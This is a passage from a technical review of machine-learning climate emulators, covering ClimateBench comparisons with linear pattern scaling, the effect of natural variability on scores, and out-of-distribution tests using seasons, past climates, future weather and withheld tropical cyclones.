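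Inspection can also reveal that a network responds to the wrong causes. The emulator described earlier predicts land temperature as 0.6T + 0.6C, where T is ocean temperature and C is carbon dioxide, but the true value is 1.2T. With a baseline of zero and T = C, a perfect explanation would attribute half of the prediction to each input. This describes the emulator correctly, but only someone who knows the physics can tell that the emulator's dependence on C is a fault. Judging locality also requires knowledge of the physics. It looked reassuring to Baño-Medina and colleagues but suspicious to the experts whom Xu and colleagues consulted.

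Xu and colleagues explained a single network for each forecast length, so another training run might have given different heat maps. Researchers have to compare several networks to learn whether explanations are robust to retraining. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the explanations of models that made equivalent predictions. When four models largely agreed on an explanation, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, but the figure was only 34.1% when the four disagreed.

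Inspecting a network in its training climate cannot show how it will respond in a warmer one, where different nonlinear parts of the network may become active, or whether errors would build up in a long simulation. The ocean emulator predicts each future map directly from the simulation's data, so it never uses its own output as input.

### The team's Bayesian follow-up

The same team next tried to estimate how uncertain the predictions were. Luo, Nadiga and colleagues (2022) used a similar DenseNet and data from the same simulation in *A Bayesian Deep Learning Approach to Near-Term Climate Prediction*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They approximated this distribution with 20 copies of the network. During training, one term moved each copy towards weights that fitted the data, and another pushed the copies apart so that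 they didn't all become the same. The average of the 20 predictions was the forecast, and their spread was the estimate of uncertainty.

Luo and colleagues tested forecasts up to 18 months ahead. The average of the 20 copies was slightly more accurate than a single DenseNet, and both were more accurate than a recurrent network called a ConvLSTM. All three also mostly beat damped persistence, a simple linear forecast in which each anomaly gradually fades. This comparison is useful, but it is a weak test against linear emulators because damped persistence cannot represent interactions between places. The linear inverse model can, but they did not test it.

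The uncertainty estimates were only moderately informative. Across all places and forecast lengths, the correlation between the spread and the error was 0.33, and it was lower for longer forecasts. If 20 predictions are well calibrated, the true value should fall outside their range about 10% of the time (2 of 21 possible positions). It fell outside more often, which means the copies' predictions were too similar overall. The spread was too small in the tropical Atlantic but too large in parts of the subpolar Atlantic, and adding more copies did not fix this. All the tests used the preindustrial climate, so they don't show whether the spread would widen appropriately in a warmer ocean.

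Luo and colleagues also designed a version of the network to address the missing teleconnections. At the network's narrowest point, where the map has 18 by 32 cells, they added a layer that connects each of the 576 cells to all the others. This removes the 44-cell limit, and they expected it to help the network learn distant influences. They published this version's architecture but no separate results, so the study does not show whether distant temperatures would have improved the forecasts.

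## Benchmark scores against a linear baseline

The North Atlantic studies did not compare their networks with a strong linear emulator. Lütjens and colleagues did so on ClimateBench, where emulators predict yearly climate from emissions. Linear pattern scaling, with about 28,000 parameters, predicted regional temperature, precipitation and heavy precipitation more accurately than the deep learning model ClimaX, which has 108 million parameters. But the benchmark's data contain natural fluctuations that a flexible network can fit as if they were responses to emissions, so the scores partly reflect the benchmark's small number of simulations.

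### The ClimateBench test

The first version of ClimateBench, published in 2022, provides 753 years of training data from the climate model NorESM2. Three of the six training simulations cover 1850–2014: one with all historical emissions, one with only greenhouse gases, and one with only aerosols. The other three cover 2015–2100 under SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5. For each scenario, the benchmark averages three runs that differ only in their starting conditions. The target maps show changes since preindustrial times. Heavy precipitation means the 90th percentile of daily precipitation in a given year.

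The only test is the period 2080–2100 in SSP2-4.5. Earlier years of that scenario don't count, because they are too similar to the training data. The spatial score measures errors in the regional pattern:

S = √⟨(p − y)²⟩ / |⟨y⟩|.

Here p and y are the predicted and simulated changes in a grid cell, averaged over the 21 test years, and the angle brackets denote an area-weighted global average. If the world warms by 2 °C on average, a temperature score of 0.08 means a typical local error of 0.16 °C. Precipitation scores are much higher because precipitation increases in some places and decreases in others, which makes the global average in the denominator small.

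A second score, G, measures year-by-year errors in the global average, and the total score is S + 5G. Lower scores are better.

### Linear pattern scaling against deep networks

ClimateBench had already tested a version of pattern scaling, which did very well. But that version used the true global temperature from the test simulation as its input, while the other emulators had only emissions. This made the comparison unfair, and later studies named deep networks as the best emulators on the benchmark. Lütjens and colleagues removed the advantage by estimating global temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Their version ignores methane, sulphur dioxide and soot.

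The table gives the spatial scores. The CNN-LSTM, a network that combines convolutions with a ten-year memory of emissions, appears twice because two teams trained the same design. Cli-ViT and ClimaX are transformers, and the Gaussian process and random forest are older machine learning methods.

| Emulator | Parameters | Temperature | Daily temperature range | Precipitation | Heavy precipitation |
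|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern scaling | 27,700 | 0.0786 | 8.02 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| ClimaX | 108 million | 0.085 | 6.69 | 2.19 | 2.68 |
| Cli-ViT | not available | 0.086 | 7.00 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| CNN-LSTM, first team | 365,000 | 0.107 | 9.92 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| CNN-LSTM, second team | 365,000 | 0.123 | 7.47 | 2.35 | 3.11 |
| Random forest | 47,500 | 0.108 | 9.20 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| Gaussian process | not available | 0.109 | 9.21 | 2.34 | 2.56 |
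| Scatter between the three runs | – | 0.052 | 2.51 | 1.35 | 1.76 |

Pattern scaling's error was about 8% lower than ClimaX's for temperature, 15% lower for precipitation and 16% lower for heavy precipitation. The temperature result is not very surprising, because local warming follows cumulative emissions almost linearly. Precipitation often doesn't, so one would expect a deep network to predict it better than pattern scaling.

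The exception was the daily temperature range, the gap between daily highs and lows, for which ClimaX's error was 17% lower. Aerosols strongly affect this gap, and ClimaX receives maps of aerosol emissions.

ClimaX also had better global scores for every variable except temperature. For precipitation, it scored 0.183 and pattern scaling scored 0.268. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the timing of emissions affects precipitation as well as their total, because a rapid rise in carbon dioxide at first reduces global precipitation and this effect fades as the planet warms. They add that the difference could also be an artefact of natural fluctuations. Across the twelve spatial, global and total scores, pattern scaling and ClimaX each did better on six.

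The table does not reliably show which deep network is best. The first team's CNN-LSTM scored better than ClimaX on both precipitation measures, but the second team's version of the same design scored worse on both.

### How natural fluctuations affect the scores

Averaging n independent runs reduces the typical size of natural fluctuations by a factor of √n. Fluctuations are therefore 58% as large in an average of three runs as in a single run, and 14% as large in an average of fifty. In ClimateBench's three-run averages, yearly temperature around Greenland and Iceland still fluctuates by up to 1.5 °C, and natural fluctuations dominate regional precipitation in southern Central America.

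These fluctuations create an error in the test data that no emulator can avoid. The three runs have a scatter of 1.35 for precipitation, so their average probably differs from the model's true response to emissions by about 1.35/√3, or 0.8. An emulator that predicted the true response exactly would still score about 0.8 instead of zero.

Fluctuations in the training data can do more harm because an emulator can learn them. If several wet decades happen by chance while emissions are rising, a flexible network may learn to predict more rain at those emission levels. Pattern scaling has only a slope and an intercept for each grid cell, so it can't fit every wet or dry decade.

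Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many emulators, each trained on different runs. Variance measures how much those predictions differ. A straight line has a large bias if the true relationship is curved, but its variance is small. A neural network can fit the curve, but its variance can be larger because it can also fit noise in the training runs.

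Suppose a network and a linear emulator are both trained on an average of n runs. The network has no bias and a variance of 6/n, while the linear emulator has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1/n. With two runs, the network's expected squared error is 3 and the linear emulator's is 1.5. The errors are equal at five runs. With fifty, the network's error is 0.12 and the linear emulator's is 1.02, because averaging more runs reduces variance but not bias.

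Lütjens and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary climate variable that responds nonlinearly to emissions and also fluctuates at random. For each number of runs, they created 2,000 training sets and fitted a small network and a straight line to each. With averages of two runs, most of the network's error came from variance. The network had smoothed out the fastest fluctuations but learned some of the slower ones. It became more accurate than the straight line at about three runs. Standard safeguards, including a separate validation set and a penalty on large weights, did not stop the network from fitting slow fluctuations.

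### Averaging more simulations

ClimateBench has too few runs to test this explanation directly. Lütjens and colleagues therefore turned to MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a German climate model with 50 runs for each scenario, and compared pattern scaling with the CNN-LSTM as follows:

1. Choose n of the 50 runs at random and average them for each training scenario.
2. Train both emulators on these averages.
3. Test both on SSP2-4.5 in 2080–2100, using the average of all 50 runs as the true value.

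They repeated this for 20 random choices of runs at each value of n. The CNN-LSTM's accuracy also depended heavily on its random seed, so they trained it 20 times for each choice, or 8,400 times in total. The test data stayed the same, so any improvement came from less noisy training data.

For precipitation, pattern scaling was more accurate with three training runs, the number used in ClimateBench. The two emulators were about equal with six runs, and the CNN-LSTM was more accurate with more. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate for every number of runs, although its advantage shrank slightly as the number increased. The next table gives the errors after training on all 50 runs.

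| Emulator | Precipitation, regional (mm/day) | Precipitation, global (mm/day) | Temperature, regional (°C) | Temperature, global (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 0.0748 | 0.0152 | 0.135 | 0.0679 |
| Linear pattern scaling | 0.0785 | 0.0152 | 0.0989 | 0.0265 |

The CNN-LSTM was only about 5% better than pattern scaling on regional precipitation, and its regional temperature error was more than a third higher.

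A benchmark with few runs can therefore rank emulators wrongly. Even with three runs, at least one of the 20 random choices of runs gave the CNN-LSTM the lower precipitation error. A different set of three NorESM2 runs might likewise have reversed the precipitation ranking on ClimateBench. The problem probably also affects ClimateSet, which tests emulators on a single run from each climate model.

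The experiment did not include ClimaX, so we don't know whether ClimaX would overtake pattern scaling with more runs. Nobody had tuned the CNN-LSTM's settings, and tuning might have improved its results on temperature too. On the other hand, Lütjens and colleagues stopped training when the error on the test data stopped improving, which gave the network some help from data it should not have used.

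The two emulators also had different inputs. The CNN-LSTM received all four types of emissions over ten years, while pattern scaling received only cumulative carbon dioxide. The network's advantage on precipitation could come from this extra information rather than from its ability to represent nonlinear relationships. The same is true of ClimaX's advantage on the daily temperature range. A linear regression with all the same inputs would help separate the two explanations.

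### What the test scenario leaves out

SSP2-4.5 lies between the training scenarios, because ClimateBench's developers wanted emulators to interpolate. Pattern scaling suits the standard scenarios, but its score on one of them is no evidence that it could accurately predict the climate in an overshoot scenario. The version tested on ClimateBench would also predict the same climate for any two scenarios with the same cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, even if one had far more aerosol pollution.

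A deep network that receives aerosol maps could distinguish those scenarios, but a good score on SSP2-4.5 does not show that it would predict the difference correctly. Carbon dioxide dominates the warming in SSP2-4.5 by the end of the century, so an emulator can score well without learning much about aerosols. The CNN-LSTM, random forest and Gaussian process all did worse on a version of SSP2-4.5 in which only aerosols changed.

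Other benchmarks have similar gaps. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues point out that ClimSim, a widely used benchmark for networks that replace cloud schemes, takes its data from a single ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate.

ClimateBench also scores only averages over many years or over the whole globe. Many users need to know how often a region will have a very wet day, or a hot day with strong wind and dry air. Pattern scaling can't estimate these frequencies by itself because it gives one smooth prediction without natural fluctuations.

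Deep networks may be worthwhile for this task, and they can use pattern scaling as a first step. In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), pattern scaling turns global temperature into a map of regional warming, and a generative network uses that map to produce random samples of the weather. The emulator in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) similarly takes a map of regional warming and the day of the year. Each sample contains daily precipitation, temperature, humidity and wind that are consistent with one another.

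Such an emulator can still reproduce the errors of the climate model it was trained on. Before fine-tuning, the 2026 emulator underestimated how often heavy rain falls on land. The coarse climate model that supplied its training data did too, so testing the emulator against that model alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Newer emulators and a new benchmark

Lütjens and colleagues recommend comparing deep emulators with pattern scaling to find out whether the deep emulators are making real progress. Some newer studies omit this comparison. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (Irvin, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generative emulator called SPF and tests it on ClimateBench's SSP2-4.5 scenario. It compares SPF with ClimaX and several other networks, but not with a linear emulator. It also scores yearly maps instead of 21-year averages and uses a finer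 grid, so its results aren't comparable with the scores above.

With 200 million parameters, SPF had an RMSE of 0.511. ClimaX's RMSE ranged from 0.546 to 0.811, depending on the grid, the size of the patches it divided the map into, and how much of the network was retrained. A new network can easily look better than an older one if its developers choose poor settings for the older one. Pattern scaling fitted by ordinary least squares has no such settings, which is another reason to include it.

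Larger networks did not reliably do better. Increasing SPF from 200 million to 600 million parameters raised its yearly error from 0.511 to 0.523. The error fell to 0.491 when Irvin and colleagues pretrained the larger network on ClimateSuite, a new collection of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models. This fits the explanation that networks trained on ClimateBench alone have too little data. Irvin and colleagues hope that ClimateSuite will reduce overfitting.

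They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which assesses a set of M random predictions x₁ to x_M against the true value y:

CRPS = (average of |xₘ − y|) − ½ (average of |xₘ − xₙ| over all pairs).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second prevents the score from penalising a realistic spread. Irvin and colleagues used the absolute error for emulators that give only one prediction. This choice greatly affects the ranking. With 100 million parameters, SPF had a higher RMSE than ClimaX (0.565 against 0.546) but a much lower CRPS (0.238 against 0.347). A linear baseline would be at the same disadvantage as ClimaX unless someone added realistic random fluctuations to its predictions.

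*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original test with a much broader one. It covers models that simulate their own climate as well as physics-based models. It requires at least three runs from each model, preferably ten, and its main scores use a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Two models tie if their scores differ by less than the uncertainty. Watson-Parris also led the first version and co-authored the study by Lütjens and colleagues.

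The new benchmark reserves all observations since 2015 for testing. That period includes nearly a third of the warming to date. In an idealised calculation with a simple climate model, adding the global temperatures of 2015–2025 to the earlier record roughly halved the variance of the estimated warming by 2050. But Watson-Parris and colleagues use this single quantity only to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming, not to rank them, because natural fluctuations can make a better model score worse.

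Further tests cover three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago, and the futures simulated by existing physics-based models. In the tests on futures, an emulator may train only on a physics-based model's simulation of the historical period and must then predict the same model's future. It therefore has to extrapolate, whereas in the original ClimateBench it could train on futures both cooler and warmer than the one it had to predict.

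## Tests on seasons, scenarios and climates left out of training

Developers can test how well an emulator extrapolates by leaving a season, an emission scenario or a type of storm out of the training data and then running the emulator on it. They don't need new observations, because a reanalysis or a simulation already supplies the right answer. Interpreting the result is harder, since an emulator may do worse on the withheld data either because it has failed to generalise or because those data are harder for any emulator to predict.

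### Seasons as a substitute for climate change

The laws of physics are the same in January and July, so a network that has learned them from winter data should also work in summer. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues built a test on this idea. To measure how much two sets of data differ, they used the energy distance:

ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Here X and X′ are random draws from the first set, Y and Y′ are random draws from the second, ‖ ‖ is the distance between two draws, and E is the average over many draws. If the first set contains temperatures of 0 and 2 °C and the second contains 3 and 5 °C, the average gap between the sets is 3 °C. The average gap within each set is 1 °C, because two random draws from the same set are equally likely to differ by 0 or 2 °C. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. It would be zero for two identical sets. The formula also works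 for multiple variables if they share a common scale.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues first checked whether errors across seasons predict errors across decades. They used 200 small network designs, varying in size and settings, to estimate a month's rainfall at one place from the temperature, water vapour and pressure-level height there. They trained one copy of each design on ERA5 data from the cooler season of every year from 1979 to 2025 and tested it on the warmer season. They trained a second copy on ERA5 data from 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025.

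In three of four regions, the network designs with smaller errors across seasons also tended to have smaller errors across the 40 years. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found this link unreliable where the long-term shift was too weak to separate good designs from bad ones. They suggest checking for this in advance by comparing each network's test error with its training error. But that comparison needs data from the later climate, so it isn't possible for 2080. Some of the correlation may also exist because certain designs estimate rainfall better in any conditions.

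### The error ratio

The main experiment used ClimSim, the benchmark for networks that replace cloud schemes. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained seven network designs, including the five best entries from a public competition. They trained each design separately on each of four seasons in each of four regions, using three random seeds, which gave 336 networks. They then tested every network on the other three seasons in its region.

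To correct for the difficulty of the test season, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on that season:

e_r = (error in season B after training on season A) / (error in season B after training on season B).

For example, suppose a winter-trained network has an error of 2 in winter and 5 in summer, a rise of 150%. If a summer-trained network of the same design has an error of 4 in summer, most of that rise occurred because summer is harder to predict. The error ratio is 5/4 = 1.25, so training on the wrong season raised the summer error by only 25%.

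In all seven designs, the error ratio tended to increase with the energy distance between the two seasons, but the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.54, so energy distance explained about 12% to 29% of the variation. One reason is that energy distance covers all the inputs, whereas each output depends mainly on a few of them. For example, winter-trained networks predicted the heat radiated down to the surface better in spring than in autumn. Spring was further from winter overall but closer in air temperature, which matters most for this output.

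Some error ratios were below 1. Networks trained on autumn data predicted certain summer cloud changes better than networks trained on summer data did, because the autumn data covered almost the whole summer range and also included more extreme values.

The experiment is too narrow to support Stanley-Clamp and colleagues' conclusion that "no current emulator has learned a sufficiently good approximation" of the physics to generalise beyond its training data. Each network was trained on only one season, but developers normally train on the whole year. A network trained on hot, humid July days has to extrapolate less to reach July 2080 than a network trained on winter does to reach any July. All seven designs represent small-scale processes in a single column of air, and the experiment scored them on stored data. It did not include ACE2, NeuralGCM or any other global emulator.

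The experiment shows that all seven designs learn relationships partly specific to their training season. A network that passed the test could still fail in a warmer climate, because greenhouse gas levels are nearly the same in every season of ClimSim.

### A small physical model against large networks

A second experiment asked whether known physics could make an emulator more robust. The task was to predict how much sunlight the surface absorbs and how much heat the atmosphere radiates down to it. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues wrote a physical model with 38 adjustable parameters, which calculates absorbed sunlight roughly as

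absorbed sunlight = S × μ × T × (1 − α).

S is the incoming sunlight, μ is the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical, T is the fraction of sunlight the atmosphere lets through, and α is the fraction the surface reflects. With S = 1,000 watts per square metre, μ = 0.8, T = 0.75 and α = 0.1, the surface absorbs 540 watts per square metre. The model has separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies and blends them according to an estimate of cloudiness.

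They compared it with two ordinary networks of about 8 million parameters each, and with four smaller networks totalling 2.1 million parameters. Each of the four predicted either sunlight or downward heat, under either clear or cloudy skies, and received only the inputs relevant to that task. The physical model's estimate of cloudiness determined how their outputs were combined.

The physical model had the lowest error ratios when tested on other seasons, but it was the least accurate in the season used for training. The ordinary networks were accurate in that season and deteriorated most in others. The specialised networks were between the two in robustness, and were much more accurate than the physical model in the training season. The pattern was the same for all four training seasons.

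A low error ratio doesn't mean a low error, however. A model that always predicted zero would have an error ratio of 1, because training would not change its predictions. In this experiment, one of the ordinary networks remained more accurate than the more robust models in every season, even though its performance deteriorated more. The physical model would be the better choice only if the shift were so large that the network's error exceeded the physical model's.

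The result gives some support to the 2021 argument for parsimony, but the physical model is not linear, and its equations probably matter more than its small size. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did not test a linear regression with a similar number of parameters. We also cannot tell how much the specialised networks gained from the split into clear and cloudy skies, because they also had fewer inputs and parameters than the ordinary networks, and used dropout.

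### Training on the past alone

Developers can test emulators that predict the climate from emissions, such as ClimaX, by withholding future scenarios, since the seasonal test does not apply to them. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues did this in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) with ClimaX and two convolutional networks, a U-Net and a ConvLSTM. They trained all three on ClimateSet simulations of 1850–2014, then tested them on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios, SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5.

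The table gives the percentage change in error for emulators of the climate model EC-Earth3, compared with their error on a random tenth of the 1850–2014 data held out of training. For emulators of a second climate model, MPI-ESM1-2-HR, every change had the same sign but was smaller.

| Test | Variable | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.90 | −3.55 | +4.82 |
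| 2015–2023 | Precipitation | +2.31 | +1.92 | +5.18 |
| SSP1-2.6 | Temperature | −3.58 | −4.23 | +4.61 |
| SSP1-2.6 | Precipitation | +4.18 | +3.77 | +4.76 |
| SSP5-8.5 | Temperature | −3.92 | −4.57 | +8.18 |
| SSP5-8.5 | Precipitation | +7.15 | +6.74 | +8.44 |

Precipitation errors rose in every test, by at most 8.44%. Temperature errors rose for ClimaX but fell slightly for the other two networks. ClimaX had the lowest errors overall and the largest percentage increases. Agana Navarro and colleagues describe this as a tension between accuracy and stability.

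These emulators were already inaccurate on the held-out historical data, with errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, whereas well-tuned emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. Such large starting errors make the increase under SSP5-8.5 look small in percentage terms. ClimaX's precipitation error rose by 8.44%, from 0.793 to 0.860, but the same absolute increase would raise an error of 0.25 by 27%. The fall in temperature error under SSP5-8.5 also suggests that the convolutional networks' errors had little to do with warming.

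Another problem is data contamination, in which information about the test data reaches a model during training. ClimaX may have learned during pretraining how the climate models in the test behave, so Agana Navarro and colleagues regard its accuracy as an optimistic upper bound. But contamination could also have exaggerated its percentage increases in error. The pretraining covered the same period as the held-out historical data, so it may have lowered the baseline error more than the error in future scenarios.

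The study also has no linear baseline. Fitting pattern scaling to the same historical simulations would have shown whether the deep networks deteriorated more than a simple emulator, which is the comparison needed to assess the 2021 claim.

Finally, the percentages don't correct for the difficulty of the test data. *Do machine learning climate models work in changing climate dynamics?* (2025) shows how this can mislead. In the baseline experiment, the emulators trained on historical data and three future scenarios and then predicted SSP2-4.5. In the harder experiment, they trained on historical data alone and predicted 2015–2023. For the climate model AWI-CM-1-1-MR, every emulator's error fell, by 4% to 22%. This is probably because 2015–2023 is easier to predict than the whole of SSP2-4.5, since losing the future scenarios can hardly have helped. An error ratio would have removed this effect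 by comparing each emulator with one trained on the test period.

### An ocean emulator in the mid-Holocene

A past climate can provide a more controlled test. About 6,000 years ago, in the mid-Holocene, carbon dioxide was close to its preindustrial level, but the Earth's orbit was slightly different, which changed how much sunlight each latitude received in each season. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator with 85 million parameters on about 290 years of a preindustrial simulation from CESM2. They ran it with the surface conditions from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation and compared the resulting ocean with the one CESM2 had simulated.

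The emulator predicts temperature and salinity at many depths, one month at a time. The user supplies the wind stress, the sunlight and the heat entering the ocean. The shift to the mid-Holocene is mild because the emulator has to handle a new seasonal cycle but almost no unfamiliar values. In every region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lie outside the range of the preindustrial simulation, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with about twice the carbon dioxide.

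Surface heat and wind contain much information about the ocean below. To find out how much, Subel and Zanna built two baselines. One is a linear regression that predicts the ocean at each location from the surface conditions there. The other is a network with the emulator's architecture that receives the surface conditions but not the previous state of the ocean. The table gives the correlation of the predicted differences between the two climates with the simulated ones.

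| Difference between the climates | Emulator | Linear regression | Surface-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, Pacific, top 500 m | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Size of temperature fluctuations, global, top 200 m | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Average temperature, Atlantic, top 150 m | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

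The emulator predicted changes in the seasons and in natural fluctuations far better than both baselines, which is good evidence that it had learned something about how the ocean evolves. Its advantage was smaller for average temperature. The surface-only network matched or beat it in two regions, and the linear regression did about as well in the Southern Ocean (0.61 against 0.59).

Correlation measures the pattern of a change, not its size. The emulator's change in the Pacific's seasonal range was only 66% as large as it should have been. The emulator also underestimated changes in average temperature, though by less than the baselines did. In the Pacific it reproduced 62% of the amplitude, compared with 41% for the regression and 38% for the surface-only network.

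The largest failure was below the surface, where the correlation for average temperature between 200 and 1,000 metres was 0.01. The emulator almost entirely failed to reproduce the slow, long-term cooling of the simulated ocean interior. Greater difficulty in emulating the mid-Holocene doesn't explain the emulator's failures. Subel and Zanna trained a second copy on the mid-Holocene simulation, and when each copy ran in the climate it was trained on, the difference between their outputs reproduced the change in the Pacific's seasonal range with a correlation of 0.99 and nearly the right size.

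Subel and Zanna also saved versions of the emulator at different stages of training. Late in training, the average correlation for the Pacific temperature change fell from between 0.44 and 0.70 to 0.21 with one random seed and 0.12 with another. In the Atlantic it fell to about zero. The emulator's error in the preindustrial climate did not reliably predict these drops. A developer who kept the version with the lowest error, as is usual, could therefore have kept one that had lost most of its response to a new climate.

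Subel and Zanna avoided those late versions because they could see the mid-Holocene results, so their main scores are somewhat optimistic. Nobody could choose a version this way for a future climate, because the right answer is not yet known.

### Weather forecasts from other climates

AI weather models can also be tested on a different climate by starting them from its weather. In an early example, *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which were trained mainly on ERA5 from 1979 onwards. They made a ten-day forecast for every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, and the weather for 2049, which came from a detailed physics-based simulation, was about 1.5 °C warmer.

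AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all made skilful forecasts in 1955, 2023 and 2049, and their temperature errors in 2049 were similar to those in 2023. But the forecasts tended to drift towards the climate of the training data. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by about 0.3 °C over ten days. In 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C a day. GraphCast's global average temperature stayed nearly constant in 2049, but only because excessive warming over the tropical oceans offset cooling over land.

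Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in both 1955 and 2023, so only about 0.04 °C of its daily cooling in 2049 seems due to the warmer climate. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) later reproduced the general cooling drift, at 0.034 °C a day, and reduced it by changing weights in the network's final layer. Raising the temperature by a constant amount after each step worked at least as well.

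This test compared forecasts with ERA5 for 1955, an analysis of observations for 2023 and the simulation for 2049. The change of source could have created a false drift, so Rackow and colleagues also started forecasts from 2020, 2025 and 2049 of the same simulation. A strong cold bias appeared only in 2049. The use of the simulation may also have helped AIFS and GraphCast, because developers had fine-tuned them on data from IFS, the physics-based weather model on which the simulation was based.

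A ten-day forecast is a much easier task than a climate projection because it starts from weather that is already warm, and the model only has to keep it warm. A cooling drift of 0.04 °C a day has little effect on a forecast, but if it continued at that rate, it would cancel 1.5 °C of warming in just over five weeks.

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that neither GraphCast nor FourCastNet 3 performed significantly worse after its training years than during them. It measured their errors relative to a physics-based forecast to correct for years with unusually difficult weather. The climate changes little in a few years, though, so this isn't evidence of how the models would perform in a much warmer one.

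### Withholding the strongest storms

A warmer climate will also bring extremes stronger than any on record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can learn about such extremes from weaker ones. ("Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the record.) They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and prepared five versions of its ERA5 training data:

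- the full data for 1979–2015;
- the data without any sample in which tropical air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed most cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- a control that lacked the same number of samples, chosen at random, but kept all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, each starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5. In ERA5, the pressure at the centre of these storms fell below 970 hectopascals.

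The networks trained on the full data or the control data forecast the storms fairly well, although the forecast storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Their storms stopped intensifying at about 980 hectopascals, and when a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened it. The smaller amount of training data can't explain this failure, because the control networks did well.

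Ordinary scores did not reveal this problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, but they would have forecast a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

The training data for these networks still included low pressures from deep storms outside the tropics, but what the networks learned from those storms did not transfer to tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. Checking whether each variable stays within its training range, as Subel and Zanna did, can therefore miss an important shift.

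What the networks learned did partly transfer between oceans. Networks trained without strong cyclones in one ocean still forecast intensification there, because their training data included similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* has since applied this idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

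FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones forecast cyclones much better. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a global database of past cyclones as well as on weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecasting system by a wider margin near cyclones than for global weather.

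These successes don't contradict Sun and colleagues' findings, because nobody had removed strong cyclones from the newer models' training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do.

### How far each test goes

The tests differ in how far the held-out data are from the training data, what the emulators' predictions are compared with, and how each test separates poor generalisation from data that are hard to predict.

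| Withheld data | Size of the shift | Source of the right answer | Check on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seasons out of four | Up to winter against summer, with greenhouse gases nearly constant | Simulation | Networks trained on the test season |
| Everything after 2014 | Up to the climate of 2100 with high emissions | Simulations | None |
| Mid-Holocene ocean | New seasonal cycle, few unfamiliar values | Simulation | Emulator trained on the mid-Holocene |
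| Weather of 2049 | 1.5 °C warmer than 2023, for ten days | Simulation | Forecasts from 2020 and 2025 of the same simulation |
| Strong tropical cyclones | Storms stronger than any tropical storm in training | Reanalysis | Networks trained with strong cyclones |

In the tests with the clearest results, researchers train a second network on the data withheld from the first. If the second network succeeds where the first fails, the missing training data caused the failure. For a much warmer climate, the second network would have to train on simulations.

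Only the mid-Holocene study included a linear emulator, and the deep network did much better than it on some measures and no better on others. The cyclone test is the only one in the table that uses a reanalysis as the reference, and it covers one type of weather in one model. Sun and colleagues call for similar experiments on other extremes, such as heat waves, some of which may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

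## Tests with a uniformly warmer ocean

Climate scientists have a standard test for conditions that no reanalysis covers. They raise the prescribed ocean temperature by the same amount everywhere, usually 2 or 4 °C, leave carbon dioxide unchanged, and compare the simulated atmosphere with that of a normal run. The atmosphere adjusts quickly, so a few years of simulation are enough. Scientists have used versions of this test on physics-based models since the late 1980s. When they applied it to emulators trained on ERA5, some simulated colder land.

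### What should happen

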